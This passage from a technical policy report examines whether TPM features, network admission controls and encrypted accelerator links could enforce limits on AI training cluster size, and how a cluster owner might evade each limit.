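The toy function is not secure, because after the changed boot an attacker could return the PCR to the approved value of 81 by extending it with a fourth measurement of 65. With SHA-256, an attacker has no practical way to find such a measurement.

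A PCR's final value reveals little by itself, so the firmware and operating system also keep a log of the individual measurements. The log is an ordinary file that an attacker could edit, so a verifier checks it by repeating the calculation with the logged measurements and comparing the result with the PCR. If the two agree, the verifier can examine each entry and does not need to know every acceptable final value in advance.

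Measured boot records software but does not stop it from running. With Secure Boot, another feature of most modern machines, the firmware refuses to start software without an approved signature. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (Moser, 2023), a master's thesis on university computer systems, explains how Secure Boot can complement measured boot by keeping out unauthorised software that might misuse the TPM. On many machines the owner can replace the Secure Boot keys and so decide which software is approved.

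The record has two gaps. A measurement identifies a program only when it loads, so the PCR does not change if an attacker takes over the program while it runs. The TPM also cannot check the first code to run, which is a root of trust, so an owner who replaces that code can send the TPM the hashes of approved firmware while running something else.

A PCR can also represent something other than software. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a "trusted lock", where one PCR is zero when a door is closed and one when it is open. A server manufacturer could in principle define a PCR for the number of accelerators connected to the server. The TPM cannot count accelerators, so some other component would have to count them correctly and send the result to the TPM over a connection that the owner could not tamper with.

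### A quote, from challenge to verification

A quote is the TPM's form of attestation, applied to the PCRs. It takes six steps:

1. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number and a list of the PCRs it wants to check.
2. Software on the server passes both to the TPM, together with the attestation key to use.
3. The TPM joins the values of the selected PCRs and hashes them into a single digest.
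4. The TPM builds a report that contains its fixed opening value, the random number, the list of PCRs, the digest and a clock reading, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The software returns the signed report, and adds the PCR values and the log of measurements.
6. The verifier checks the attestation key's certificate, the signature, the opening value and the random number. It then recomputes the digest from the PCR values, checks the log against those values and compares the log entries with a list of approved software.

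The software has to supply the PCR values separately because the full set might not fit in the TPM's response. If a PCR changes after the TPM signs the digest but before the software reads the values, the two will not match, and the software has to request a new quote.

The software that carries a quote cannot alter it without invalidating the signature, but it can still withhold or delay it. A verifier therefore has to treat a missing quote as a failed one. A valid quote describes the server only at the time when the TPM signed it. A server could produce a quote in the morning and restart with different software in the afternoon, and the verifier would find out only at the next challenge.

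Until recently, a verifier also had to assume that the TPM's firmware was the expected version. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) introduced a way to check the version cryptographically. A flaw in the firmware could undermine everything the TPM signs, so a licensing authority would want to refuse versions with known flaws.

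### Non-volatile storage, counters and the clock

PCRs lose their contents at a restart, so a TPM also has non-volatile memory, which keeps data without power. The platform firmware and the owner can each reserve areas of this memory, and each area has its own rules about who may read, write or delete it. An area may hold ordinary data, a set of bits that can be switched on but not off, a value that can be changed only in the way a PCR can, or a counter. The firmware can also create a permanent area by making its deletion depend on a condition that nothing can satisfy.

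A TPM's counters are monotonic, meaning they only go up, by one at a time. Deleting a counter and creating a new one does not reset the count, because the new counter starts at least as high as any earlier counter on the same TPM. This protects against replay, in which an attacker restores an old copy of data. If the data include the counter's value at the time of saving, software can compare that value with the current one and detect that the copy is out of date.

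Frequent updates would wear out the non-volatile memory that stores a counter, so the specification includes a hybrid counter. The TPM keeps the hybrid counter's current value in ordinary memory and copies it to non-volatile memory only occasionally. If the power fails before the TPM saves the latest value, the counter skips ahead when the TPM restarts, so it may overcount but never goes back.

The TPM's clock counts milliseconds, but only while the TPM has power. A thirty-day permission based on this clock would allow thirty days of operation, however long the server was switched off in between. The owner can move the clock forward but can only move it back by clearing the TPM, which resets the clock to zero. A permission that remained valid after clearing could then run for its full term again. The specification allows the firmware to prevent this by disabling the clear command. The TPM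 cannot determine the date on its own, so a permission that ends on a particular day needs a signed timestamp from a party the licensing authority trusts.

### Sealing a secret

Sealing ties a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, to a condition. The software sends the secret and the condition to the TPM with the command TPM2_Create. The TPM encrypts them together under one of its storage keys and returns the result, which the software saves on disk. The secret can usually be at most 128 bytes, enough for four 256-bit keys. To seal anything larger, the software encrypts the data with an ordinary key and seals only that key.

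To get the secret back, the software loads the encrypted copy into the TPM with TPM2_Load, shows that the condition holds and sends TPM2_Unseal. If the condition is that certain PCRs have their approved values, the TPM releases the secret only after a boot with approved software. Another TPM cannot decrypt the copy, so the owner cannot recover the secret by moving the disk to a different server.

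The TPM cannot control a secret after releasing it. The secret is then in the server's memory, where any software with access to that memory can copy it and reuse it later, even after the condition for its release no longer holds. A signing key can have the same kind of condition without this drawback, because the private key stays inside the TPM and the software receives only signatures. However, a TPM is too slow to use such a key on large amounts of data.

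### Authorisation policies

A condition on a key, a sealed secret or a storage area is called an authorisation policy. Any rule that a TPM enforced about clusters would have to take this form. The main building blocks are:

- **PCR state:** selected PCRs have particular values.
- **Stored value:** a counter or other stored number is equal to, above or below a given value.
- **Clock:** the clock or a count of restarts is within a given range.
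- **Signature:** the holder of a particular key has signed an approval, which may have an expiry time and may be valid only for the current session.
- **Delegated policy:** the holder of a particular key has signed the policy itself.

Suppose that a licensing authority wants a TPM to release a key only if the server runs approved firmware, a counter is below 1,000 and the authority has signed a fresh approval. The TPM represents this policy as a single hash, which it builds up in much the same way as a PCR value. In slightly simplified form:

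D1 = H(0 ‖ "PCR" ‖ approved PCR values)

D2 = H(D1 ‖ "counter" ‖ the counter's identifier ‖ "below 1,000")

D3 = H(D2 ‖ "signature" ‖ the authority's public key)

Only D3 is stored with the sealed key. To get the key, the software opens a session, which starts a running value at zero, and sends one command for each condition. The PCR command updates the running value with the actual PCR values, so different firmware produces a different result. The counter command fails if the counter has reached 1,000, and the signature command fails if the signature is invalid. At the end, the TPM releases the key if the running value equals D3. If a PCR changes between the check and the release, the TPM does not release the key.

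When a policy checks several conditions one after another, all of them must hold. To offer alternatives, the policy's author lists the hashes of several acceptable policies, and the TPM accepts a session that matches any of them. One alternative might require all three conditions above, and another only an emergency signature from the authority.

Delegated policies keep sealed secrets usable after a firmware update. An update changes the PCR values, which would lock every secret sealed to the old ones. If the secret instead accepts any policy signed by the authority, the authority can sign a new policy for each approved version without resealing the secret. The same method could raise a limit after a server is sold. Lowering a limit is harder, because the owner can keep using the old signed policy unless it contains a condition, such as a counter value, that can invalidate it.

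Checking a counter does not increase it, so under the counter condition, software could obtain the key any number of times while the counter stayed at 999. However, the specification includes a storage area, protected by a PIN, that counts each successful use and refuses further ones after a set number. If the policy includes this area, a TPM can limit how often software uses a key without relying on the software to keep count.

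None of these building blocks refers to the number of accelerators in a cluster or the speed of their links. A policy can depend on those facts only if a trusted component has recorded them in a PCR or a storage area, or if an authority has checked them some other way before signing. In both cases, the cluster-specific part of the limit relies on something outside the TPM.

### Speed and capacity

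A separate TPM chip usually takes between a few tens and a few hundred milliseconds to produce a signature, depending on the product and the algorithm. Increasing a counter in non-volatile memory typically takes tens of milliseconds. A TPM that takes a tenth of a second per signature can sign ten messages per second. In that tenth of a second, an ordinary H100-generation network card can send 5 gigabytes.

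The connection to the TPM is also slow. The Trusted Computing Group mentions the Low Pin Count bus, an old design for simple components, as a typical way to attach a TPM. This bus carries four bits at a time at 33 megahertz, or at most about 17 megabytes per second. The eight network cards of an H100 server can together send 400 gigabytes per second, about 24,000 times as much. Even the 1 gigabyte per second that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested for traffic leaving a pod is about 60 times what the bus can carry. A TPM therefore cannot encrypt or inspect the traffic between accelerators.

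Traffic limited to 1 megabit per second, the lowest limit proposed, would fit on the bus, but the owner's software would have no reason to send it through the TPM. A TPM can easily release a key that a network card then uses to encrypt traffic at full speed, since this takes only one TPM operation per session or per day.

Storage is also limited. A typical TPM chip has several kilobytes of non-volatile memory, and certificates take up part of it. A list of 100,000 accelerators, with a 32-byte identifier for each, would need 3.2 megabytes. The TPM could store a 32-byte hash of the list, and software could keep the list on disk and check it against the hash. This would reveal any change to the list, but not whether the accelerators on it were the ones connected.

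### Types of TPM and related devices

The specification defines what a TPM does, but manufacturers can build it in different ways. The Trusted Computing Group's short introduction, *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, lists five types in rough order of security and cost. Of these, discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs matter most for servers.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip and usually has some protection against physical attack. However, the wires connecting it to the host processor are exposed on the circuit board, and in many servers the TPM is a small plug-in module that the owner can remove.

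A firmware TPM is a program that runs on the main processor in a protected mode. It has no exposed wires and is often faster, but it shares hardware with the software it is supposed to be separate from. NVIDIA's *Software Architecture* describes a firmware TPM that runs as a trusted application in the processor's "secure world", alongside a small operating system for security services.

A virtual TPM is software that a cloud provider supplies to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Its PCRs describe the virtual machine, and whether it can be trusted depends on the software running beneath that machine. One server can run dozens of virtual machines, each with its own TPM, so counting virtual TPMs does not show how many servers there are.

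The secure world in NVIDIA's example is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that can run any program its maker or user installs. A TPM offers only a fixed set of commands, whether it is a separate chip or a program inside a TEE. A TEE could run a program that counted connected accelerators or applied a complicated licence, provided it received reliable information. But this flexibility brings a larger and more varied body of code, which is more likely to contain a flaw.

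A hardware security module (HSM) is a more powerful and expensive device than a TPM, often an expansion card or a separate box on the network. Banks and certificate authorities use HSMs to protect valuable keys. Many HSMs can produce thousands of signatures per second, and some erase their keys if they detect tampering. An HSM does not normally record how a server started, so it cannot replace a TPM for that purpose. A licensing authority would more likely use one to protect the key it uses to sign permissions.

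O'Gara and colleagues use "TCM" for a broader class of cryptographic modules. Their conclusions about TCMs may not apply to TPMs, because a TCM may have functions that the TPM specification does not include.

An authority also could not assume that every existing server has a TPM. Moser reported in 2023 that TPMs were widespread in PCs, partly because Windows 11 requires one, but less common in servers, and that servers in the data centre he studied often lacked them. He expected hardware with TPMs to cost more and to improve security only slightly there, since outsiders had no physical access to the machines. His assessment assumes that the operator is trustworthy, but an authority enforcing a cluster limit cannot assume this.

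## Which limits existing TPM features could enforce

A licensing authority restricted to today's hardware could base limits on a TPM's signed reports, on keys that the TPM releases only under set conditions, or on the TPM's identity, which the owner cannot copy.

Suppose an owner has 40 servers with eight accelerators each, 320 in all, and may join up to 64 accelerators, or eight servers, for any one job. The owner may run five jobs at once, each on its own group of eight servers, but may not combine the groups. The owner has a strong incentive to combine them anyway, because at the speed of the Llama 3.1 405B run, 64 H100s would need nearly 13 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while 320 would need about two and a half.

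### Reports from each server

For a limit based on reports, the authority approves a disk image containing an operating system, the accelerator drivers and a counting program. The counting program lists the server's accelerators, its network cards and the other servers its jobs exchange data with, then extends a PCR with a hash of this inventory. When the authority asks for a quote, the server also returns the inventory and the boot log. The authority can check that the server loaded the approved program and that nobody edited the inventory after the program hashed it.

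Most of the parts for this already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attestation service for data centres. The service collects measurements from a small agent program on every server, compares them with a list of approved versions and stores the result. A program that runs early in the boot process can also measure selected files, so the authority could add the counting program to the approved list.

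The operator can also give each server asset tags, such as its location or department, and store a hash of them in the TPM for the service to check. The authority could use such tags to label the five groups A to E. But a tag only records what someone assigned to the server, so a server tagged A can still have a cable to group B.

If the owner keeps to the permission, the authority receives 40 valid quotes. Each inventory lists eight accelerators and the seven other servers in the group, and by combining the inventories the authority can reconstruct five groups of 64. An owner who joins all 320 accelerators can produce much the same reports:

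| What the owner does | Valid quotes | Largest group reported | Largest group in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the permission | 40 | 64 | 64 |
| Registers only eight servers, but joins all 40 | 8 | 64 | 320 |
| Sends quotes in the morning, then restarts all 40 servers with other software | 40 | 64 | 320 |
| Links the five groups through a storage server that passes on gradients | 40 | 64 | 320 |

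The authority would notice the unregistered servers only if it knew from sales records how many the owner had bought. It could detect restarts because a quote contains a count of them. The next morning, it would see that the servers had restarted, but not what they had run in between, and the owner could say the restarts were for maintenance. The storage server is the hardest to detect because every job has to load data from somewhere, and the counting program would have to distinguish training data from gradients.

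The approved image could also refuse to run a job on more than eight servers, and deny the owner the administrator access needed to change that rule. This would prevent a larger cluster for as long as the image ran, and the TPM would prove to the authority that the server had started with that image. But the TPM does not stop the owner from starting the servers from another disk, and the accelerators will then work as before. Secure Boot does not stop this either if the owner controls its keys. The authority will only receive a quote that fails its checks, or no quote at all.

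The consequences then depend on what the authority can take away. It could fine the owner, or ask the manufacturer to refuse the owner spare parts, software updates and further sales. These penalties may deter a company that expects to buy more accelerators. But they come after the cluster has started work, and an owner who already has everything needed for one large run can ignore most of them.

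### A key that the job needs

Encryption can make the refusal immediate. The authority encrypts something a job needs to run and gives the key only to servers in an approved state. In the example, the encrypted item might be the software that coordinates a job across several servers.

Each of the eight servers in group A first has its TPM create a key pair whose private key the TPM will use only while its PCRs have the approved values. The TPM also signs a statement that the key has this restriction. The authority checks the statement, encrypts the software key with the server's public key and sends it back. When the server starts with the approved image, its TPM decrypts the software key, and the coordinating software can run. This software connects to the seven other servers in the group and refuses to connect to any others.

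The other 32 servers may have the same encrypted file on their disks, but their TPMs cannot recover the key from group A's copies. The authority can issue each group a different key, so the groups cannot read each other's messages. The number of servers in a group then depends on how many copies of the key the authority has issued, so the authority does not have to rely on the owner's count.

Bartock and colleagues describe a similar system for cloud customers who want to keep their programs secret from other users and from the provider. The customer encrypts the program and leaves the key with a key broker, a service that releases keys only when a request meets the customer's policy. The policy can contain any rules, such as a requirement that the server has passed attestation. A broker could also limit how many servers get a group's key, for example by refusing group A's key to a ninth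 server.

All this holds only while the owner needs the encrypted file. Training software such as PyTorch, which can coordinate thousands of accelerators, is free and open source. An owner who installs it on all 40 servers needs neither the encrypted file nor the keys held in the TPMs.

Data would be a better choice if it belonged to someone other than the owner. A hospital could require that its patient records go only to approved servers, and a company could do the same with a model that the owner wants to fine-tune. But most of the text for training a large language model comes from the public web, and the owner can collect it without asking the authority. The approved image would also have to stop the owner from copying decrypted data, since one copy on an ordinary disk could supply the other 32 servers.

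The accelerators' own management software looks more promising. An H100 server, for example, needs a program from Nvidia to set up the direct links between its accelerators. If Nvidia encrypted this program, it could withhold the key from servers outside an approved group. But existing copies are not encrypted and would still work with accelerators already sold, unless the accelerators themselves were made to reject them. Reuel and colleagues' open questions include a stronger version of this idea, in which code and model parameters would run only with a licence that the chip itself verifies. In both cases, the accelerator would enforce the limit, and the TPM would at most help to deliver the key.

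### Admission to the network

A network switch can block traffic itself because it lies on the path between servers. Standards for deciding which devices may use a network are well established, although their designers had offices and campuses in mind. *802.1AR*, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, starts from the problem that many networks serve public places or cannot be completely secured physically, so their operators need to authenticate each device.

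In this standard, the manufacturer gives each device an initial identity, and the network's administrator can add a local one. A TPM can hold the keys for both. According to *IDevID and IAK*, in the documentation of the open-source attestation system Keylime, the TPM generates the initial keys at the factory and the manufacturer certifies them. They should last for the life of the product. Because the private key stays in the TPM, the owner cannot copy one server's identity to others as a file.

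A second standard, IEEE 802.1X, controls network access at the switch. When a device connects, its switch port at first carries only authentication messages. The switch passes these to an authentication server, which checks the device's certificate and asks the device to sign a challenge. If the signature is valid and the device is on the list of permitted devices, the switch opens the port. Trusted Network Connect, a set of specifications from the Trusted Computing Group, adds a check of the device's state before admission. The device can use a quote from its TPM for this check.

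The 40 servers in the example have 320 network cards for traffic between accelerators, so they occupy 320 switch ports. The authority gives the authentication server five lists of eight servers, and the switches keep each group on its own virtual network. Each server must prove its identity on eight ports, which takes less than a second if its TPM needs a tenth of a second per signature. A ninth server that tries to join group A can prove that it is genuine, but the switch will not forward its traffic to the group because the server is not on the group's list.

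Separating the groups at the switch is more secure than separating them on the servers. In the data centre that Moser studied, software on each server assigned virtual machines to their virtual networks, and he warned that an attacker who compromised this software might move freely between the networks. An owner with administrator access could change these assignments directly.

This limit prevents a larger cluster only if the cluster's traffic goes through the authority's switches. It would work in a rented data centre where the landlord ran the network and kept the switch cabinets locked. An owner who controls the switches can turn off 802.1X or buy others that don't require a credential.

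The owner may be able to avoid identity checks by switches by cabling the servers directly to each other. In the usual method of averaging gradients, each server can exchange data with just two neighbours, so the owner could arrange the 40 servers in a ring, with each server connecting four of its eight network cards to each neighbour. This would take 160 cables. Other traffic, such as messages between distant servers, would be slower than through switches.

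The 802.1X standard covers Ethernet and related local networks, but a large share of AI clusters use InfiniBand, a separate technology with its own management system. The direct links that join a whole rack of newer accelerators do not go through Ethernet switches either.

The authority could try to ensure that the owner leaves the admission rules enabled. *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, combines 802.1AR identities with TPM quotes and logs for network equipment. A switch with its own TPM could use this method to prove that it had started with approved firmware, and the authority could have the switch's settings measured as well. But the evidence would cover only the switches that the owner presented for checking, so it would not reveal a second network in the same building.

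Combining all three limits would do little to stop a determined owner, who could get around the reports, the withheld key and the admission rules by running different software on the servers and connecting them over an ordinary network.

### Who can refuse service

TPM checks can restrict even a hostile owner if that owner wants something from whoever runs the check. Online games are the clearest example, because a player who cheats usually owns the PC. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites games as an existing use of hardware-enabled mechanisms, a broad class that also includes cluster limits.

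The games publisher Activision announced in its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) that PCs would need a TPM and Secure Boot to play its shooter *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*. After the launch in November 2025, Microsoft's servers would verify these settings remotely, because cheating software could fake a check that ran only on the player's PC. TechRadar's *Activision's Call of Duty Black Ops 7 also has TPM 2.0* (2025) reported that a competing shooter, *Battlefield 6*, had the same requirements.

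According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), by June 2026 players whose PCs failed the check could play only one limited mode in each of two games, and only against others whose PCs had failed. If one team member's PC failed, the restriction applied to the whole team. Some failures had nothing to do with cheating. For example, certain versions of AMD's TPM firmware returned an error during attestation, and the player had to install an update.

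The evidence that this reduces cheating comes mostly from Activision. Its *Ready for Launch* (2025) claims that nearly 99% of games in the October 2025 test were free of cheaters. But the test came before remote attestation began, and Activision was also using machine learning to detect suspicious play, so the figure does not show how much the TPM requirement contributed. Techopedia later reported claims that players could bypass the protections, along with Activision's reply that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

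The check can also miss hardware outside the PC. Some players connect their controller through a small device that alters its signals, for example to steady their aim. The PC can pass attestation with such a device attached, so Activision looks for inhuman patterns in how people play. A hidden cable between two groups of servers presents the same problem because it does not change the software that either group measures.

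Activision can refuse service to a player who fails attestation because it runs the servers that match players with one another. The player's PC still works, but they cannot use it to join matches. No one can cut off the owner of 40 servers in this way, because all the machines needed for training are already in the building. The owner also has far more to gain from evading a limit than a player does. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms of this kind are not usually designed to withstand an attacker with ample resources and physical access to the hardware.

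The owner of valuable data can also refuse service, as Abbas and Aslam (2023) show in *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing*. Their system lets a cloud provider store a customer's encrypted data anywhere but read it only in countries the customer permits. The customer encrypts the data and shares the key only with an independent attestation server. A program on each cloud server gets the server's location from a satellite receiver, converts the coordinates to a place name and extends PCR 15 with a hash of the name. PCRs 0 to 7 record the server's firmware and software. If the quote shows approved software and a permitted place, the attestation server encrypts the data key so that the cloud server's TPM will release it only while all these PCRs keep their values.

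Abbas and Aslam tested this on one physical machine, with a virtual TPM, an Android phone as the satellite receiver and ten simulated storage devices to represent ten regions. The TPM took 0.743 seconds to release the key, which was needed only once after each start. The system slowed writing by about 0.5% for files between 1 megabyte and 1 gigabyte. The test shows that the software works and adds little delay, but not that it resists attack or works across a real cloud.

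A cluster limit could use almost the same design, with the number of connected accelerators in PCR 15 instead of the place name. Abbas and Aslam assume that the servers are physically secure, and they acknowledge that an administrator with physical access could record a permitted location on a server that was somewhere else. Recording a false number of accelerators would be no harder. A server that met the limit when it received the key could also connect to other servers later and keep using the key.

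The refusal works because the provider wants the customer's business and the customer can withhold the key. An accelerator's owner would be in the provider's position only when training on someone else's confidential data.

Moser's thesis comes closest to a real computing cluster, as it deals partly with bwForCluster NEMO, a research cluster in Freiburg. The cluster's servers load their operating system over the network at every start and also receive an encrypted configuration file. The key for this file is in a small memory field meant for inventory numbers. Moser proposed replacing this key with one that each server's TPM generates and keeps. At each start, the boot server would encrypt a temporary key so that only that server's TPM could decrypt it.

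Moser built a proof of concept on a small laboratory network with a single client PC, not on NEMO itself. The TPM only stored a key. It sent no quotes, and he did not seal the key to approved software. In his measurements, Secure Boot caused no clear delay, while combining the operating system's parts into one signed file added about five seconds. He did not measure the TPM's effect but expected no delay from it.

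The operator of the boot server could use this design to keep a machine out of the cluster, because a machine without the right TPM could not read its configuration. The design protects the operator from intruders. An intruder with full control of a server could use its TPM to decrypt the temporary keys, but could not extract the TPM's private key, and would lose access to later keys when the operator regained control. The owner of an AI cluster would usually operate the boot server, and so would decide which machines to admit.

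### Where proof is enough

The case for TPMs is much stronger if the 40 servers belong to a cloud provider and the party with permission for 64 accelerators is a tenant. The tenant cannot change the cables, replace the switches or start the servers from another disk. The provider can label each server with its attestation results in the scheduling software, which decides where jobs run. Bartock and colleagues explain how to do this in Kubernetes and OpenStack, two widely used systems. The scheduler would then assign the tenant's job only to the eight servers labeled as group A.

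The provider can count a tenant's accelerators from its billing records without a TPM, but a regulator may not want to rely on those records alone. With TPM quotes, the provider can show the regulator which software its servers started with, including the software that enforces the limit. Bartock and colleagues consider such reports extremely useful for compliance audits. If the provider also requires servers to pass attestation before it starts a job or releases a key, the records can show that the job ran only on servers that met the rules.

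A company that owns its servers might also want to prove that it keeps to a limit, perhaps to retain an export licence or reassure a partner. Inspectors could count its servers and trace the cables once, and the company could send quotes between visits to show that the approved software was still running. The same controls would help the company enforce the limit against its own employees, such as an engineer who wanted to borrow group B's servers. All three limits work against someone who has neither the administrator's passwords nor the keys to the server room.

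Proof is also useful if a cooperative owner later stops complying. If the authority requested quotes every day, it would learn within about a day that the 40 servers had stopped sending valid ones. A run of 10²⁵ operations on all 320 accelerators would still need about two and a half years, so the authority could send inspectors or impose sanctions long before the model was finished. This warning would not cover servers the owner had never declared. The authority would also have to investigate false alarms, since the AMD fault shows that compliant machines can fail too.

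TPMs are attractive mainly because the authority could start with hardware already in place, though it is less clear how widely they are installed. Abbas and Aslam describe TPMs as available on almost all PCs and servers, whereas Moser found that data-centre servers often lacked them. Where a server has a TPM, the remaining work is mostly software: the counting program, the list of approved versions and the service that checks the quotes. This would cost far less than designing a new accelerator, and the authority would not have to wait for owners to replace their existing ones.

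Even if the owner cooperates fully, the TPM's evidence covers only the server's host software, not the accelerators. Similarly, Ansari considers AMD's protected virtual machines less relevant to governing advanced AI because their attestation mainly covers the host processor. He gives more weight to the H100's protected mode, which runs on the accelerator itself.

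## What the accelerators and their links would need

### The gap between the TPM and the links

In an H100 server, the TPM is on the motherboard with the host processor. The host processor communicates with the accelerators over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in devices. The accelerators exchange data with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link, and with other servers through network cards. A cluster limit has to act on NVLink and the network cards, but the chain from the TPM to these links breaks in several places.

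The TPM has no information about the links unless software supplies it. The host processor can list its own PCIe devices and network cards, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that it may lack information about the rest of the cluster. Network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them. Management programs can assemble a fuller description, but the owner runs those programs.

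The TPM also has no control over the links, and an accelerator can start without a key from it. Nothing binds a TPM to particular accelerators either. The eight accelerators of an H100 server are usually on a separate board, which the owner can move to a server with a different TPM. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each one compares identifiers with the others and stops working in an unfamiliar combination. The maker would have to build this check into the accelerator.

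### What an accelerator can prove about itself

Recent accelerators have their own root of trust. According to Ansari, who draws on the RAND paper about the fixed set, Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture. The H100 starts only firmware with a valid signature and can produce signed reports about its state. Nvidia says it has authenticated the firmware of its data-centre accelerators since the V100, a 2017 model.

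The accelerator sends its reports through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one component in a machine check another. The exchange resembles a TPM quote, with the driver on the host processor as the verifier. The driver checks the accelerator's certificates, sends a random number and receives signed measurements of the firmware and settings. The two sides then agree on a session key to encrypt their later messages.

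Unlike a TPM's record of the server, this evidence comes from the accelerator itself and does not require trusting the host. A licensing authority could therefore confirm remotely that a chip is a genuine H100 with approved firmware.

However, the accelerator does not need anyone's approval to run. Nvidia designed these reports for confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes this as extending the protected area from the host processor to the accelerator. A customer can read the report and send data only if the report is valid. But an owner who wants to train a prohibited model with their own data can ignore the report or leave the protected mode off.

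A maker could build a stricter check on an existing root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both are open-source designs for small security processors that store keys, check firmware and sign measurements. OpenTitan can be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one, while Caliptra is a block for data-centre processors and similar chips. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend either design for enforcing rules on accelerators, because outsiders can inspect it. That would help when the owner and the authority distrust each other. The maker would still have to write firmware that applies the limit and give the security processor control over the accelerator's ports, because a root of trust does not limit connections by itself.

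### Encryption as a way to limit connections

Encryption can provide that control. Each port on the accelerator gets an encryption engine, a circuit that encrypts all outgoing data and rejects incoming data not protected with an accepted key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and adds a code to detect forgeries. An owner could still connect an extra accelerator to the cable, but without the right keys it could not read the data it received, and the other accelerators would reject its messages.

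Petrie and Aarne describe a way to distribute the keys. Each accelerator has a small security processor, which generates a random session key for outgoing data. It encrypts a copy of this key with each permitted partner's public key and sends the copy to that partner. Each partner decrypts its copy inside its own security processor and loads the session key into its engine for incoming data. Whoever chooses the permitted partners therefore controls how large the cluster can be.

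In a group of 64 accelerators that all exchange data, each would hold 64 session keys, one for its own outgoing data and 63 for data from the others. At 32 bytes per key, these take about 2 kilobytes. A separate key for each pair would require 2,016 keys across the group. Accelerators also often send identical data to several partners at once, and with pairwise keys the sender would have to encrypt that data once for each partner.

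Sharing one key among all of a sender's partners weakens security. An owner who extracts the keys from a single accelerator can read the data of every sender whose key that accelerator held and forge messages from those senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of what it has sent, using the private key that never leaves the sender. This would reveal forged messages but would not prevent anyone with the stolen keys from reading the data.

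The limit also fails if the owner can turn off the encryption, if any port lacks an encryption engine, or if software can copy the keys. Existing accelerators were not designed to prevent these failures, although some now have much of the necessary hardware.

### What Nvidia's accelerators encrypt

The H100 has circuits to encrypt PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. O'Gara and colleagues concluded that protecting several accelerators together would probably require encryption hardware at the NVLink ports. Nvidia instead offers a mode for the H100 and the similar H200 that protects eight accelerators as a group without encrypting the links between them. Release notes quoted in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirm that these links are unencrypted. Nvidia says attestation in this mode covers the configuration of both the accelerators and the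 switches that join them.

Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, has the missing circuits. Nvidia advertises "inline protection" for NVLink on Blackwell, but its software took longer to support the feature. In August, Nvidia's release notes (2025) still listed protection for the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, only when customers used one at a time. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight B200s worked with a newer driver. This delay suggests a maker can put security circuits in a chip and activate them after the sale.

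The next generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain with 72 accelerators, 36 host processors and the links between them. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts every internal connection, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has entered production. If the group of permitted accelerators were a complete rack, the makers would not have to invent much new encryption hardware.

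Other manufacturers' accelerators would need similar features, or buyers could switch to them to avoid the limit. VentureBeat names AMD's Helios rack as an alternative to Rubin, and O'Gara and colleagues mention chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. These chips may use different links and security processors, so a method designed around NVLink would have to be adapted for them.

The best public measurements of the performance overhead of confidential computing are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They ran each job twice on a single server with eight B200s, using the same disks, with confidential computing on and off.

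| Test | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up data across four accelerators | 185 gigabytes per second | 156 gigabytes per second | 16% slower |
| Short message between two accelerators | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | about 4 times as long |
| Training step, model with 41 billion parameters | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% longer |
| Same model, using 8-bit numbers for much of the work | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% longer |
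| Training step, model that uses only some of its 43 billion parameters for each token | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% longer |

Asad and Grunseid give the slowdown in the first test as 10%, but their bandwidth figures imply 16%. They attribute the longer training steps entirely to encrypted communication between accelerators, because the calculations ran at almost full speed. Running a finished model was about 1.5% to 3% slower in well-configured tests. This agrees with Nvidia's claim of up to 98% of normal performance, which Nvidia bases on tests of running finished models, not training them.

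An owner would notice a slowdown of 10% or more in training. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept extra costs of 1% or 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong support from senior decision-makers. If they are right, buyers might reject encryption of all links under an ordinary regulation but accept it under a treaty or as a condition of an export licence. The accelerators could instead check only a random sample of messages, though O'Gara and colleagues expect such occasional challenges to be less secure than full encryption.

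Connections between servers are a harder problem for now. Confidential mode prevents a network card from reading a B200's memory directly, so data must pass through the memory of both host processors. Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between servers, but they found that the encrypted connection between a B200 and its host carried about 10 gigabytes per second, because only one processor core at a time does the encryption. An ordinary network card of the H100 generation can carry 50 gigabytes per second, so a large cluster using confidential mode today might exchange data between servers at a fifth of the normal speed or less.

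This slowdown would burden honest users without enforcing a strict limit. A pod of 256 accelerators could still send out about 2,560 gigabytes per second, compared with the 1 gigabyte per second that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested. A new standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, should eventually let accelerators and network cards exchange protected data directly. Asad and Grunseid expect this to remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers in their server did not yet support it.

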